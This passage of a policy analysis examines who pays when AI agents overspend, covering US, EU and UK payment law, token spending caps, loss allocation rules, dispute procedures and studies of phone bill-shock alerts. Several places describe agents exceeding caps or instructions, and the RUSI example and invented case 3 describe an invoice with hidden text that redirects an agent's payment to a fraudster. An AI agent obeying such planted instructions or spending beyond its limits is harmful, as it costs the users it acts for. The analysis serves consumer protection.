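Citi's clause conflicts most clearly with Regulation E when a thief uses a leaked login. The customer gave the login to the agent, not to the thief, and carelessness does not raise the limit on the customer's liability. The clause is probably not void, though, because it makes an exception for applicable law and so gives way where Regulation E applies. Wells Fargo's terms have a similar exception.

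The law also makes withdrawing access simpler than Wells Fargo's terms do. Benton notes that customers can notify the bank by phone, in person or in writing, and that notice counts once they have taken reasonable steps to give it. A customer who telephones does not need a certificate. But telling the agent to stop, or deleting its app, does not count as notice to the bank.

The terms may therefore affect customers' behaviour more than their rights. Someone who has lost $2,000 to a thief may never file a claim after reading in the terms that they approved the payment. Customers who do file may not get a public ruling. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, and few people would hire a lawyer over a few thousand dollars.

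On December 7, 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

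An inquiry into unfairness could reach further than a case about one payment, because a clause made lawful by its exception for applicable law can still mislead customers about what they owe. But California's power is limited because Citi, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo operate under national charters, and federal law restricts how far a state can regulate such banks. Private lawsuits may resolve more of these questions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

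### Unauthorised payments in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose at most €50 when someone misuses a stolen card or login, and nothing if the customer could not have noticed the theft beforehand. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same pattern with a £35 limit. Under both laws, customers must report the payment without undue delay once they know of it, and within 13 months at the latest.

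These limits are more generous than the American ones, but customers lose their protection if they were grossly negligent. That could matter a great deal for agents, since customers have a duty to keep their login details safe. PSD2 lets customers use a licensed firm to start payments for them, and the bank cannot hold this against them. Giving a bank password to an AI company without such a licence is riskier, because the bank could call it gross negligence.

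PSD2 has no equivalent of the American passage about a relative or colleague who exceeds their permission. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with the bank, and national law decides when one party can consent for another. If the user approved the purchase with a fingerprint, the payment is authorised even if the agent made a mistake beforehand. If the agent acted alone with a stored login, the customer can deny having consented. The bank then has to prove consent, and its own record that somebody used the login correctly is not necessarily enough.

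Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse many scam victims who sent a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule protects consumers whom a scammer deceived, so a bank could argue that it does not apply if the scammer deceived only the agent.

### A refund for unexpectedly large charges

Article 76 of PSD2 gives payers a refund even for payments they authorised, if the payee started the payment or it went through the payee. This includes card payments. Two conditions apply:

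1. When the payer authorised the payment, the authorisation did not state the exact amount.
2. The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The payer has eight weeks from the debit to ask for a refund. The bank then has ten business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal. UK payers have the same right.

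Article 76 does not help much with ordinary shopping. A user who approves a finished cart does not meet its first condition, because they have approved an exact amount. A mandate for groceries up to €200 arguably meets that condition, but if the agent then spends €180 on coffee, the total is hard to call unexpected because it is below the ceiling the user chose. What the agent bought is irrelevant, since Article 76 concerns only the amount.

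It fits metered AI charges much better. Suppose a user lets an AI company charge a stored card each month for whatever the agent has used. The bill is normally about €30, and one month it is €900. The user never agreed to an exact amount, and past bills make €900 unexpected, so both conditions appear to be met. Automatic top-ups are a harder case. In the earlier example, 12 top-ups of $20 went through overnight, but the user had agreed to the price of each one, so they would have to persuade the bank to look at the night's total.

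The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on it in November 2025, but it will apply only after a long transition, so PSD2 still governs payments. Under the agreement, banks will have to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. The European Commission's 2023 draft also proposed to treat card charges that a merchant starts on its own like direct debits, which customers can reverse within eight weeks without giving a reason. That would cover automatic top-ups as well as variable bills.

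Consumers in the EU and the UK can also undo many purchases without involving a bank. They can generally cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving the goods and return them. The buyer of the 30 bags of coffee could do this for the price of postage. The right does not cover fresh food, or flights and hotel rooms for particular dates, so it would not help the family whose agent booked the wrong weekend. American federal law has no general right of this kind for online purchases.

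### Why a bill for tokens is different

A bank refund reverses a payment but does not cancel the debt. If a user gets €900 back under Article 76, the AI company can still claim it under its contract. The company can sue, pass the debt to a collector or close the account. Epic Games closed the accounts of customers who disputed charges.

If a thief steals a credit card number and spends $900, the cardholder owes at most $50, but if a thief steals an API key and uses $900 of tokens, the key's owner may owe all of it. In the second case, the thief never uses the owner's card. The AI company charges it with the owner's standing permission, so the card issuer will probably regard the charge as authorised.

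Providers' terms usually put this risk on the customer. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, account holders were responsible for all activity under their account, and prepaid credits were non-refundable and expired after a year. Support replies in the earlier Gemini cases were similar, and the refunds customers did get were partial and appeared to be goodwill.

These terms resemble the AT&T tariff that made Jiffy Lube pay for hackers' calls, but they have less legal force. A tariff filed with the FCC bound customers much as a law would, and a court could not simply set it aside as unfair. An AI company's terms are an ordinary contract, which judges have more freedom to interpret or refuse to enforce.

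Customers can argue that a company breaks its own promise if it offers a spending cap and keeps supplying tokens past it, so the contract does not allow a charge for the excess. Warnings about delays weaken this argument. Google warns that long-running tasks may pass a cap, so the user whose research agent ran for 92 hours would find the argument hard to make. David's case is stronger, unless the misuse was so fast that the excess built up during the ten-minute delay.

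Customers can also argue that the service was faulty. A 2019 EU directive on digital services entitles consumers to a price reduction if a service falls short of the contract or of what they can reasonably expect. In the UK, a trader must provide services with reasonable care and skill. An agent that reads the same files all night probably falls below both standards. If the agent works competently but fails at a hard problem, the service is not clearly faulty, and the user would normally still owe for the tokens.

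German courts might add a duty to warn, as the Bundesgerichtshof did in the case of the router that stayed online. An AI company measures use far more closely than an internet provider did in 2009, so it would have difficulty arguing that it lacked the technology to warn customers. The same judgment would weaken the claim of a customer who ignored the first high bill.

### Unfair terms and deceptive practices

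In the EU and the UK, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A term is unfair, broadly, if it puts the consumer at a heavy disadvantage, contrary to good faith. Courts can apply this test to a term that makes the consumer pay for every use of a stolen key, whoever was at fault, but they generally cannot use it to decide that a clear price, such as $50 per million output tokens, is too high. The company would have a much stronger case for the stolen-key term if it had offered a working cap and the customer had turned it off.

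Under British law, a person who buys API access is a consumer if they are acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, although the company may argue that all API customers are businesses. A hobbyist who clicked through business terms can therefore still be a consumer, but a plumber who uses the API key for invoices cannot.

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but customers usually have to show both that they had no real choice and that the terms were extremely harsh. The Federal Trade Commission has broader authority. It can act against deception, and also against a practice that causes substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid, if the benefits do not outweigh the harm. It used that test in its cases over children's in-app purchases. A consumer whose agent can spend without limit by default, and who sees the total only later, is in much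 the same position as the parents in those cases.

The FTC's powers do not guarantee refunds, however. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, although most state laws on deceptive practices let them sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* took away the agency's main way of getting money back through the courts, and the remaining ways are slower and narrower. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first.

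Spending caps are probably the easiest target for an FTC deception case. Many customers will take the word "limit" literally, even though the company knows that charges can exceed it for ten minutes or for the length of a task. A warning elsewhere in the documentation may not correct that impression, because the FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it leaves on ordinary customers.

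## Dividing the losses between user, AI company, merchant and bank

*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that US law cannot hold an AI agent responsible. An agent also has no money of its own, so when it overspends, a person or a company has to bear the loss. Current law often leaves that loss with the user. Lawmakers could instead make the card issuer refund the user, as it does after a fraud, or make the firm that runs the agent pay. They could also let the merchant bear the loss through chargebacks, split it between firms, or rely on guarantees and insurance.

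A good rule puts the loss on someone who could have prevented it cheaply and can afford to pay. It should leave users a reason to take care, and it should not depend on refunds that a small AI firm could never pay. Four invented cases help to compare the rules:

1. A user sets a $100 cap with an AI company. The agent falls into a loop and uses $1,000 worth of tokens, $900 over the cap.
2. A user asks for one $40 lamp. The agent buys twelve for $480, so the user has spent $440 on lamps they did not want.
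3. An agent reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions and pays $900 to a fraudster.
4. A teenager on a parent's account approves $250 of token use over the family's cap.

### Leaving the loss with the user

Several American banks adopted terms in November 2026 that leave the loss with the user. The best argument for this is that the user chose the agent, worded the request and set the limits, and may be the only one who knows what the request meant. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper on a meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, gives the example of a shopper who forgets to tell the agent how much freezer space they have, so the agent buys more frozen food than will fit. The shopper could have prevented that more easily than anyone else.

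The argument is much weaker for a loop. Suppose an AI company has a million users, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a loop that costs $900. The average user can expect to lose 90 cents a year, which is too little to justify an hour of checking settings. Together, the users can expect to lose $900,000 a year. If the company could prevent these losses by spending $300,000 a year on better software, it should do so, but it has little reason to if its customers bear the losses.

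Users also have little chance of getting their money back. People at the bankers' meeting doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against the firms that supply agents, whose terms often require arbitration, as Wells Fargo's do. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, calls the situation "the new refund trap" in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. He suggests giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. This is good advice under any rule, but it only limits the user's losses and gives no one else a reason to prevent them.

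### Refunds from the card issuer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limited how much bank customers could lose to thieves. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Card networks later promised even more protection, and they cover the cost with fees that merchants pay. Similar protections might help people trust AI agents.

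Consumer groups have also wanted banks to refund more than theft. The National Consumer Law Center and others backed a 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have covered payments that fraudsters tricked customers into making. Congress did not pass it.

Issuers can afford refunds and already have staff who handle disputes. Banks at the meeting expected customers to call them first when an agent makes a mistake, because technology companies have usually offered little customer service. Regulators can also reach issuers easily. A legal commentary published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, makes this point about the state's financial regulator.

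But an issuer can do little to prevent most of these losses. It might notice a payment to a suspicious account, but it cannot see that the user wanted one lamp or that the AI company had promised to stop at $100. An issuer that has to pay for mistakes it cannot see may refuse agents' purchases. JPMorgan already blocks agents from shopping with credit card details customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

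A rule that covered only cards could also push agents towards other ways of paying. The bankers' white paper warns that agents looking for lower costs may choose new payment systems with fewer protections, including ones that use cryptocurrency. The user might save a little on the price and lose the right to a refund without noticing.

Full refunds could make some users careless, since someone who expects the bank to pay has less reason to read an approval screen. Making the user pay the first $50, as US credit card law allows for unauthorised charges, would reduce this problem. But it would be unfair in the loop case, because the user took care by setting a cap.

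### Making the firm that runs the agent pay

The firm that runs the agent, whether an AI company or an app maker, receives the request and controls the software, so it can fix a fault for every customer at once. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

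Agency law partly supports this view. A human agent, such as an estate agent, owes the client loyalty and care and must follow instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear whether AI software owes any of these duties. Making the firm behind the software responsible would remove that uncertainty.

The firm should pay only when the agent goes beyond a clear limit or instruction. The bankers' white paper describes a user who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them, about 20 apples. The firm should pay for that mistake, because an ordinary shopper would have understood the request. But if the firm also had to pay when a user asked for "the best laptop for my needs" and disliked the result, it would probably charge more or ask for approval at every step.

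This limit would not stop an agent from following its instructions but choosing a more expensive shop because that shop pays the AI company a commission. Some people at the meeting suggested banning such payments, much as US law bans kickbacks for referrals in home-buying. A ban would work better than refunds here, because few users would learn that a cheaper shop existed.

When a large AI company waives a charge for its own tokens, it loses only what the tokens cost to produce, which is usually less than the price. An app maker that resells those tokens still has to pay the AI company, even if it refunds its customers. Suppose an app has 2,000 customers and a faulty update sends 100 of their agents into the $900 loop. Refunding those customers would cost the app maker $90,000, which could bankrupt a five-person company.

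The app maker can limit this risk in advance. If it reserved money before each call and kept the overshoot to $5 per customer, the most it could lose from spending over the caps would be $10,000, even if every agent failed. If the AI company let spending pass a cap that the app maker had set with it, the AI company should bear the excess.

Some of the bankers' guests doubted that regulators could improve behaviour by shifting liability. They may be right about rare or unpredictable mistakes, but firms already know how to make caps work. The rule also cannot help people who buy things with agents they built themselves, because there is no separate firm to pay. The AI company would still be responsible for its own token cap, but the user would have to pay for a wrong purchase.

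### Charging the loss back to the merchant

Merchants could end up paying for losses even if nobody decides that they should. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that they may face chargebacks for purchases the consumer had authorised an agent to make. The best argument for making merchants pay is that they can see the cart, could query an unusual order, and can resell returned goods.

But twelve lamps may be a normal order for a café, and the shop cannot know that the user wanted only one. Merchants that had to pay for such mistakes would probably raise prices or block agents. Some already block them, and agents that browse without buying also add to a shop's computing costs. The bankers expect a large rise in disputes to overwhelm a chargeback system built for purchases by people.

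A narrower duty makes more sense. If the goods are unused and the shop can resell them, it should accept a return, as most online shops in the EU and the UK already must. If sending back the eleven lamps costs $30, the loss falls from $440 to $30, and there is much less to argue about. But a merchant should bear the full loss if it received a signed mandate for one lamp and sold the agent twelve.

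### Splitting the loss between firms

The UK splits the cost of refunding many scam victims equally between the customer's bank and the bank that received the money. This gives both banks a reason to stop scams. The customer's bank can question an unusual payment, and the receiving bank, which opened the fraudster's account, can watch for money moving through it. The banks can make the customer bear up to £100 of the loss and can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent.

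It is unclear whether these rules cover agents. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives the hypothetical example of a very small business that lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment, and that the scam rules do not apply because the fraudster deceived software rather than a person.

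RUSI distinguishes permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details from permission to choose whom to pay. This is useful because software can enforce the narrower permission. Lawmakers could close the legal gap between deceiving a person and deceiving that person's agent by treating the two the same.

Splitting a loss gives the firm best placed to prevent it less reason to do so. If three firms each paid $300 of a $900 loss, none of them would want to spend more than $300 to prevent it. A split therefore works best when each firm can do something different to stop the payment, as the two banks can in a scam. It makes less sense in the loop case, where only the AI company failed to enforce the cap.

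### Guarantees and insurance

A firm can also promise to cover an agent's mistakes, as American Express did in April 2026 when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions. The customer must have a US card issued by American Express, and the agent must have registered with the company. The agent must also send American Express a record, called "purchase intent", of the purchase that the customer approved.

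If the agent buys something different from what the customer requested, the customer first tries to return it. American Express then covers the full transaction and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. It may refuse when the request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The company can change the terms at any time, and its page says it will offer the protection "in the future".

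Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the cardholder and the merchant if only the agent made a mistake. American Express is well placed to make this promise because it issues the card, runs the network and deals directly with merchants. The promise probably costs little for now, since few people were using agents to shop, according to Fortune (2026). A company that wants to attract early users may become less generous as claims grow.

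Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against agents' wrong purchases. The first agent built with the company's developer tools shops through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. If someone overlooked a quantity of twelve when confirming the cart there, American Express could argue that they had approved the order, so a guarantee is more useful when the agent buys without asking for confirmation.

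Insurance could help small firms keep their promises. One person at the bankers' meeting proposed that states license AI providers and require surety bonds. With a surety bond, an insurer pays customers if the firm cannot, then tries to recover the money from the firm. Insurers would have good reason to charge less to firms whose caps worked.

State money transmitter licences could be too expensive for small AI companies. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that getting licensed in 49 states can cost $1 million or more and take two years. A single national bond would suit small firms better, especially if its size depended on how much their agents could spend. An app limited to $20 a month per user would need a much smaller bond than one that could spend $5,000.

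### The four cases under each rule

The table shows who would pay for the unwanted spending before anyone returns the lamps. In every case the user pays for the first $100 of tokens and for the one lamp they ordered. The "provider" is the firm that runs the agent. Under the refund rule, the user also pays the first $50. The split extends the British principle to the firms at each end of a payment, although the British rules cover only scams. The guarantee follows the American Express terms.

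| Rule | Loop, $900 | Extra lamps, $440 | Fraudster, $900 | Teenager, $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | User $900 | User $440 | User $900 | User $250 |
| Issuer refunds | Issuer $850, user $50 | Issuer $390, user $50 | Issuer $850, user $50 | Issuer $200, user $50 |
| Provider pays | Provider $900 | Provider $440 | Provider $900 | Provider $250 |
| Merchant pays | AI company, as seller, $900 | Shop $440 | Fraudster, or the firm that processes the fraudster's card payments, $900 | AI company, as seller, $250 |
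| Equal split | Issuer $450, AI company $450 | Issuer $220, shop $220 | User's bank $450, fraudster's bank $450 | Issuer $125, AI company $125 |
| Guarantee | Probably user $900 | American Express $440 | Probably American Express $900 if the agent used its card, otherwise user | Probably user $250 |

No single rule handles all four cases well. The guarantee covers the lamps but probably not the loop, because its terms apply to purchases, not metered use. It probably excludes the teenager's spending too, because a person approved it and the agent made no error. A merchant chargeback can't recover money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer. A refund from the issuer helps the user in every case, but the user might still owe the AI company for the tokens unless the law also cancelled that debt.

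It makes more sense to combine the rules:

- In the loop case, the AI company should not be able to charge for anything above a cap it accepted. If it has not yet collected the money, nobody needs a refund.
- The user should return the extra lamps. The provider should pay the postage, along with the price of anything the shop can't take back, because the request for one lamp was clear.
- The user's bank should refund the $900 paid to the fraudster, because the user needs the money quickly and already deals with the bank. It could then recover half from the fraudster's bank and half from the provider.
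- The AI company should cancel the $250 unless it can show that the parent approved the extra spending or had authorised the teenager to do so.

The bank would lose money on the third case if the provider went bankrupt, so it would have a reason to require providers to carry a bond or insurance before accepting their agents. This could protect customers of small firms without making every firm get 49 state licences.

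Users would still have to pay for losses caused by vague requests and their own typing errors. They should also pay for losses they could have stopped after a clear warning, as the German customer did after his first high internet bill. A parent who gave the teenager the passcode for raising the cap should usually pay too. These limits would give users good reason to be careful, so a $50 charge on every claim would add little.

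### What the issuer can see

A card issuer sees the merchant and the amount of a payment, but usually not what was bought or what instructions the user gave the agent. According to the PYMNTS report on the banking conference, an agent may also get access to more of a customer's bank account than one purchase requires.

In the loop case, the issuer sees a charge from a familiar AI company. In the second case, it sees a $480 charge from a lamp shop, and in the third, it may see a first payment to an unfamiliar account. The $250 token charge looks the same whether the parent or the teenager approved it. Only the payment to the fraudster gives the issuer much reason to be suspicious.

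Agents also make some fraud checks less reliable. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that a bank may flag a payment that starts far from the customer's home, but an agent may run on a server in another region. Even a careful bank may not be able to tell that someone has taken over an agent supplied by another company.

American Express wants agents to send it more information. The developer tools it announced in April pass on the purchase intent the customer approved, and it says another service, then still in development, will share the contents of the cart for use in disputes. In October, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) described a framework that checks whether a purchase matches the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays.

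The issuer still relies on what the agent sends it. If the user asked for one lamp and the agent recorded twelve, the record would match the cart, so settling a dispute also requires the original request kept by the provider. The issuer doesn't need to see the request for every purchase, and seeing them all would give it a detailed record of the household's life, so the provider could release a request only when the user disputes the payment.

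### Records and burden of proof

US law already makes banks and card issuers prove that a payment was authorised. When an AI agent makes the purchase, the AI company has most of the proof, so the company should have to produce it.

| Party | What it should record | What it should have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| User | The date of the complaint, ideally with screenshots | That they reported the problem in time |
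| Provider | The original request, any mandate, caps and changes to them, who approved each change and how, and what the agent read before paying | That the spending was within the request and the cap |
| AI company, if separate | Token use, with times, and any cap the app maker set | That it stopped when it should have |
| Merchant | The cart, any conditions it received, and delivery | That it delivered the order and met those conditions |
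| Issuer | Payment details, warnings it sent, and the time of the complaint | That it acted on the complaint in time |

If the provider has no record, the user should win the dispute. This rule is easy for providers to meet because the software can save the request and the result automatically. Since records kept by the provider alone would be easy to doubt, the app should give the user a copy of the request and the limits before the agent starts. The merchant's copy of the cart can confirm what the agent ordered.

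The user should not have to explain why the agent failed. The bankers' white paper points out that deception is difficult to prove when nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. But if the user asked for one lamp and the agent ordered twelve, comparing the request with the order is enough to show the error. Whether planted text caused it matters when the firms divide the loss among themselves, but the user should not have to wait for that answer to get a refund.

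The same records protect honest firms. If a user asked for twelve lamps and later regretted it, the original message would show the request. Spoken requests are harder to check, so the app should show the user a written version before it spends a large amount.

One proposal at the bankers' meeting was to copy the US system for credit report disputes. Consumers could ask for the data behind an agent's decision, and the firm would have to investigate and correct any error. This could help regulators find bias or hidden commissions. But the white paper warns that the process can be slow, firms would object to revealing trade secrets, and credit disputes usually concern a single decision, whereas an agent may make a long series of payments. The request, the limits and the receipts are usually enough to settle a spending dispute without examining the model's inner workings.

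### Steps and deadlines in a dispute

Existing payment rules already provide most of the deadlines that a dispute procedure needs. A workable version could run as follows:

1. The user reports the problem to the issuer or the provider, whichever is easier. The firm that receives the complaint tells the other. The user has at least 60 days from the first statement showing the charge, as under US credit card law, and longer if the statement did not reveal the problem.
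2. The provider pauses the agent's spending. Nobody collects the disputed amount or closes the user's account because of the complaint.
3. The provider hands over its records within, say, five business days.
4. The issuer decides within ten business days of the complaint, or refunds the user provisionally while it investigates.
5. The firms settle the loss among themselves, and the user does not have to take part.

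The ten days come from Regulation E. A US bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it gives the customer provisional credit in the meantime. British banks normally have five business days to reimburse a scam victim, but they can pause that period while they gather information. If the loss is in tokens and the provider is also the AI company, the issuer may not be involved, and the provider should meet the same deadlines.

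A rule also has to prevent large numbers of small claims. If an agent makes hundreds of payments of a few cents, the user should be able to dispute the whole task in a single claim. The provider could then produce one log, and the issuer could open one file.

### Proposed laws and industry rules

American lawmakers have not yet settled on a rule for dividing losses. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster asked what should happen when an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make. Paige Pidano Paridon, representing the large banks' policy group, replied that Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Paridon also asked who counts as the consumer when an agent acts, but did not suggest who should pay.

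Senator Warner's plan goes further. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A fiduciary duty would help users whose agents favoured a shop that paid commissions, but it would help less with the lamps, since a loyal agent can still make a mistake. Issuers could use a registry to see which agents are safe to accept, but joining should not be so expensive that only large firms can afford it.

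Only a small minority at the bankers' meeting wanted new legislation. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that industry consider its own rules, like those of the card networks, to bind developers, merchants and banks. A standards body could certify agents, and payment networks could refuse uncertified ones. Industry rules would be faster to introduce than a law, and a network can punish members that break them. But the companies that write the standards may favour themselves, and cards' stronger protections developed alongside laws that already limited customers' losses. It would be safer to set a legal minimum for refunds and leave the technical details to industry rules.

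The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, says in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal addresses AI agents acting on people's behalf but still leaves too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), leave open whether it would protect people well enough when agents are involved.

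The proposal would be most useful against badly designed services. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. An app that hid its spending cap or nudged users to remove it might break that rule. Sellers of games and other products aimed at minors would have to turn off paid virtual currencies for underage users until a parent approved them. The same default would suit the teenager's case, though the provision covers virtual currencies, not tokens.

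The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations. Fines would give large AI companies a strong reason to comply, but the user would not get the $900 back. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the act would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force. There is still time to add a rule on who pays when an agent exceeds its limits.

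## Checking whether consumers end up better off

A rule can cut surprise charges and still leave consumers worse off. Firms that lose this revenue may raise other prices, and a warning can lead people to give up use that was worth the price. So a regulator has to look at everything consumers pay and what they get for it. Economists who studied the American phone alerts disagree about whether the alerts helped.

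### How fewer surprise charges can raise the basic price

Suppose an app costs $20 a month per customer to run. Half of its customers watch their use and stay within their allowance. The other half lose track and pay $16 a month for extra use, which costs the app $6 to supply. If competition leaves the app with no profit, it charges a monthly fee of $15, because one customer of each kind together bring in $46 and cost $46. The careful customer pays $15 and the other pays $31.

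Now an alert makes the second customer stop at the allowance. The app loses the $16 charge and has to raise the fee to $20 for both customers. Whether they gain depends on what the extra use was worth to the customer who lost track.

| Value of the extra use | Careful customer | Customer who lost track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Loses $5 | Gains $9 | Gains $2 |
| $12 | Loses $5 | Loses $1 | Loses $3 |

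In the second row, the customer stops because the use is worth less than its $16 price. But the fee has gone up, so even this customer ends up slightly worse off. On average, consumers gain only if the use the alert prevents would have cost more to supply than it was worth. The app could avoid the average loss in the second row by cutting the price of the extra use to $8. The customer would keep buying it, the fee would be $19, and the two customers together would be as well off as before.

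### The study of students' phone bills

Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how alerts would have affected customers. The customers were students at an American university that resold a national carrier's plans. An earlier draft of the paper, Grubb and Osborne (2011), describes 1,366 students and 16,283 monthly bills. One popular plan cost $14.99 a month plus 11 cents a minute. Three others cost between $34.99 and $54.99 a month, included several hundred minutes, and charged 35 to 45 cents for each extra minute. Students on plans with an allowance exceeded it 16% of the time.

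The draft also tested whether students kept track of their minutes. After an unusually busy first fortnight, a student who did would call less if the next fortnight fell in the same billing month, but not if it fell in a new one. Grubb and Osborne found no such difference. The university's contract made it hard for students to check their balance, so other customers may have been more attentive.

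The model follows each student through three steps:

1. The student guesses how much they will call and chooses a plan.
2. During the month, the student makes only calls worth more than some minimum value, without knowing how many minutes are left.
3. After each bill, the student learns more about their own use and may switch plans.

Students' plan choices reflect how much they expected to call, and comparing those choices with their bills showed that they were overconfident, meaning that they underestimated how much their calling could vary. In the draft, they underestimated their uncertainty about their own average use by 82%, and the changes from month to month by almost half. An overconfident student picks an allowance that looks just right and gives little thought to the price beyond it. The published study estimates that this mistake cost consumers $76 a year.

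With prices held fixed, alerts would have saved each student about $103 a year, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings*. That figure probably counts only the money, not the value of the calls students would have given up. When carriers could change their prices in the model, alerts lowered average consumer welfare (the value of the calls minus what consumers pay for them) by $33 a year.

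The 2011 draft shows how such a loss can arise. In its simulation, a carrier sells a plan with 295 minutes for $61.28 a month. With prices fixed, alerts cost carriers about $34 a year per consumer, but consumers gain only $17 because they also give up calls that cost the carrier almost nothing to supply. When carriers can respond, they raise the fee to $73.99 and include 374 minutes. Their profits recover, and consumers end up $32 a year worse off. Some consumers misjudge the new plan because they never expected to pay overage charges and so see mainly a higher fee. They switch to a plan that charges 50 cents for every minute, and call less.

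The estimates changed between versions. The 2011 draft gives a loss of $25 in its abstract and $32 in its text, while Jiang's *An Empirical Model of the Effect of “Bill Shock” Regulation* (2014) cites a 2013 draft with a loss of about $2. The predicted price changes also differ. Included minutes rise in the 2011 draft, but Osborne says in the University of Toronto's *Cell phone 'bill shock' warnings can leave consumers worse off* (2015) that they fall in the final study. Every version predicts a loss, but its size is uncertain. All of them simulate alerts for one group of students instead of observing what happened after 2013.

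The published study also found that alerts would have had little or no effect if consumers had not been overconfident. In the 2011 draft, if consumers have no biases, carriers sell a single unlimited plan for about $78 a month, and consumers gain roughly $200 a year. Osborne therefore prefers policies that help people forecast their use, such as better summaries of past use. An app could likewise show users what their last ten tasks cost, including the highest, lowest and average.

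### Whether people know that they lose track

Grubb (2015), in *Consumer Inattention and Bill-Shock Regulation*, uses a theoretical model to explain when alerts help. In the model, consumers know their contract terms but may not know how much they have already used. If some consumers pay attention and others wrongly believe that they will, alerts raise total welfare and can benefit consumers.

Alerts can do harm if people know that they lose track of their usage and allow for it. Grubb (2012), in *Dynamic Nonlinear Pricing*, describes a carrier that spends 5 cents on each minute and charges nothing up to a limit and 50 cents a minute after it. Suppose a customer expects to be over the limit one time in ten. Without an alert, the customer treats every minute as costing 5 cents, a tenth of 50 cents, which equals the carrier's cost. The table shows what this customer does with one-minute calls.

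| Value of the call | No alert | Alert, before the limit | Alert, after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Skips it | Makes it | Skips it |
| 20 cents | Makes it | Makes it | Skips it |
| 60 cents | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it |

Without an alert, the customer makes every call worth more than its cost and no others. With an alert, the customer makes some calls worth less than they cost the carrier, and later skips calls worth four times their cost.

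The surprise charge also lets the carrier offer light users a cheap plan. A heavy user who would exceed that plan's limit four times in ten would expect to pay 20 cents a minute on it, so they stay on a more expensive plan. Grubb predicts that with alerts, carriers would charge the two groups more similar mark-ups. Light users would pay more and heavy users less, and total welfare would fall if the market was fairly competitive.

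New users of AI agents probably resemble the consumers who do not foresee the problem, because they have no past bills to go by. A developer who runs agents every day may already allow for overruns. This is another reason to let businesses with negotiated contracts opt out of the alerts.

### A study that found a gain

Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Model of the Effects of “Bill Shock” Regulation*, using nationally representative phone bills that covered all carriers. With prices fixed, alerts made consumers $53 million a month better off and cost carriers $117 million a month. After carriers changed their prices, consumers gained $132 million a month and carriers gained $175 million. Monthly fees, allowances and overage prices all fell, and the number of households with a mobile plan rose from 41 million to 49 million.

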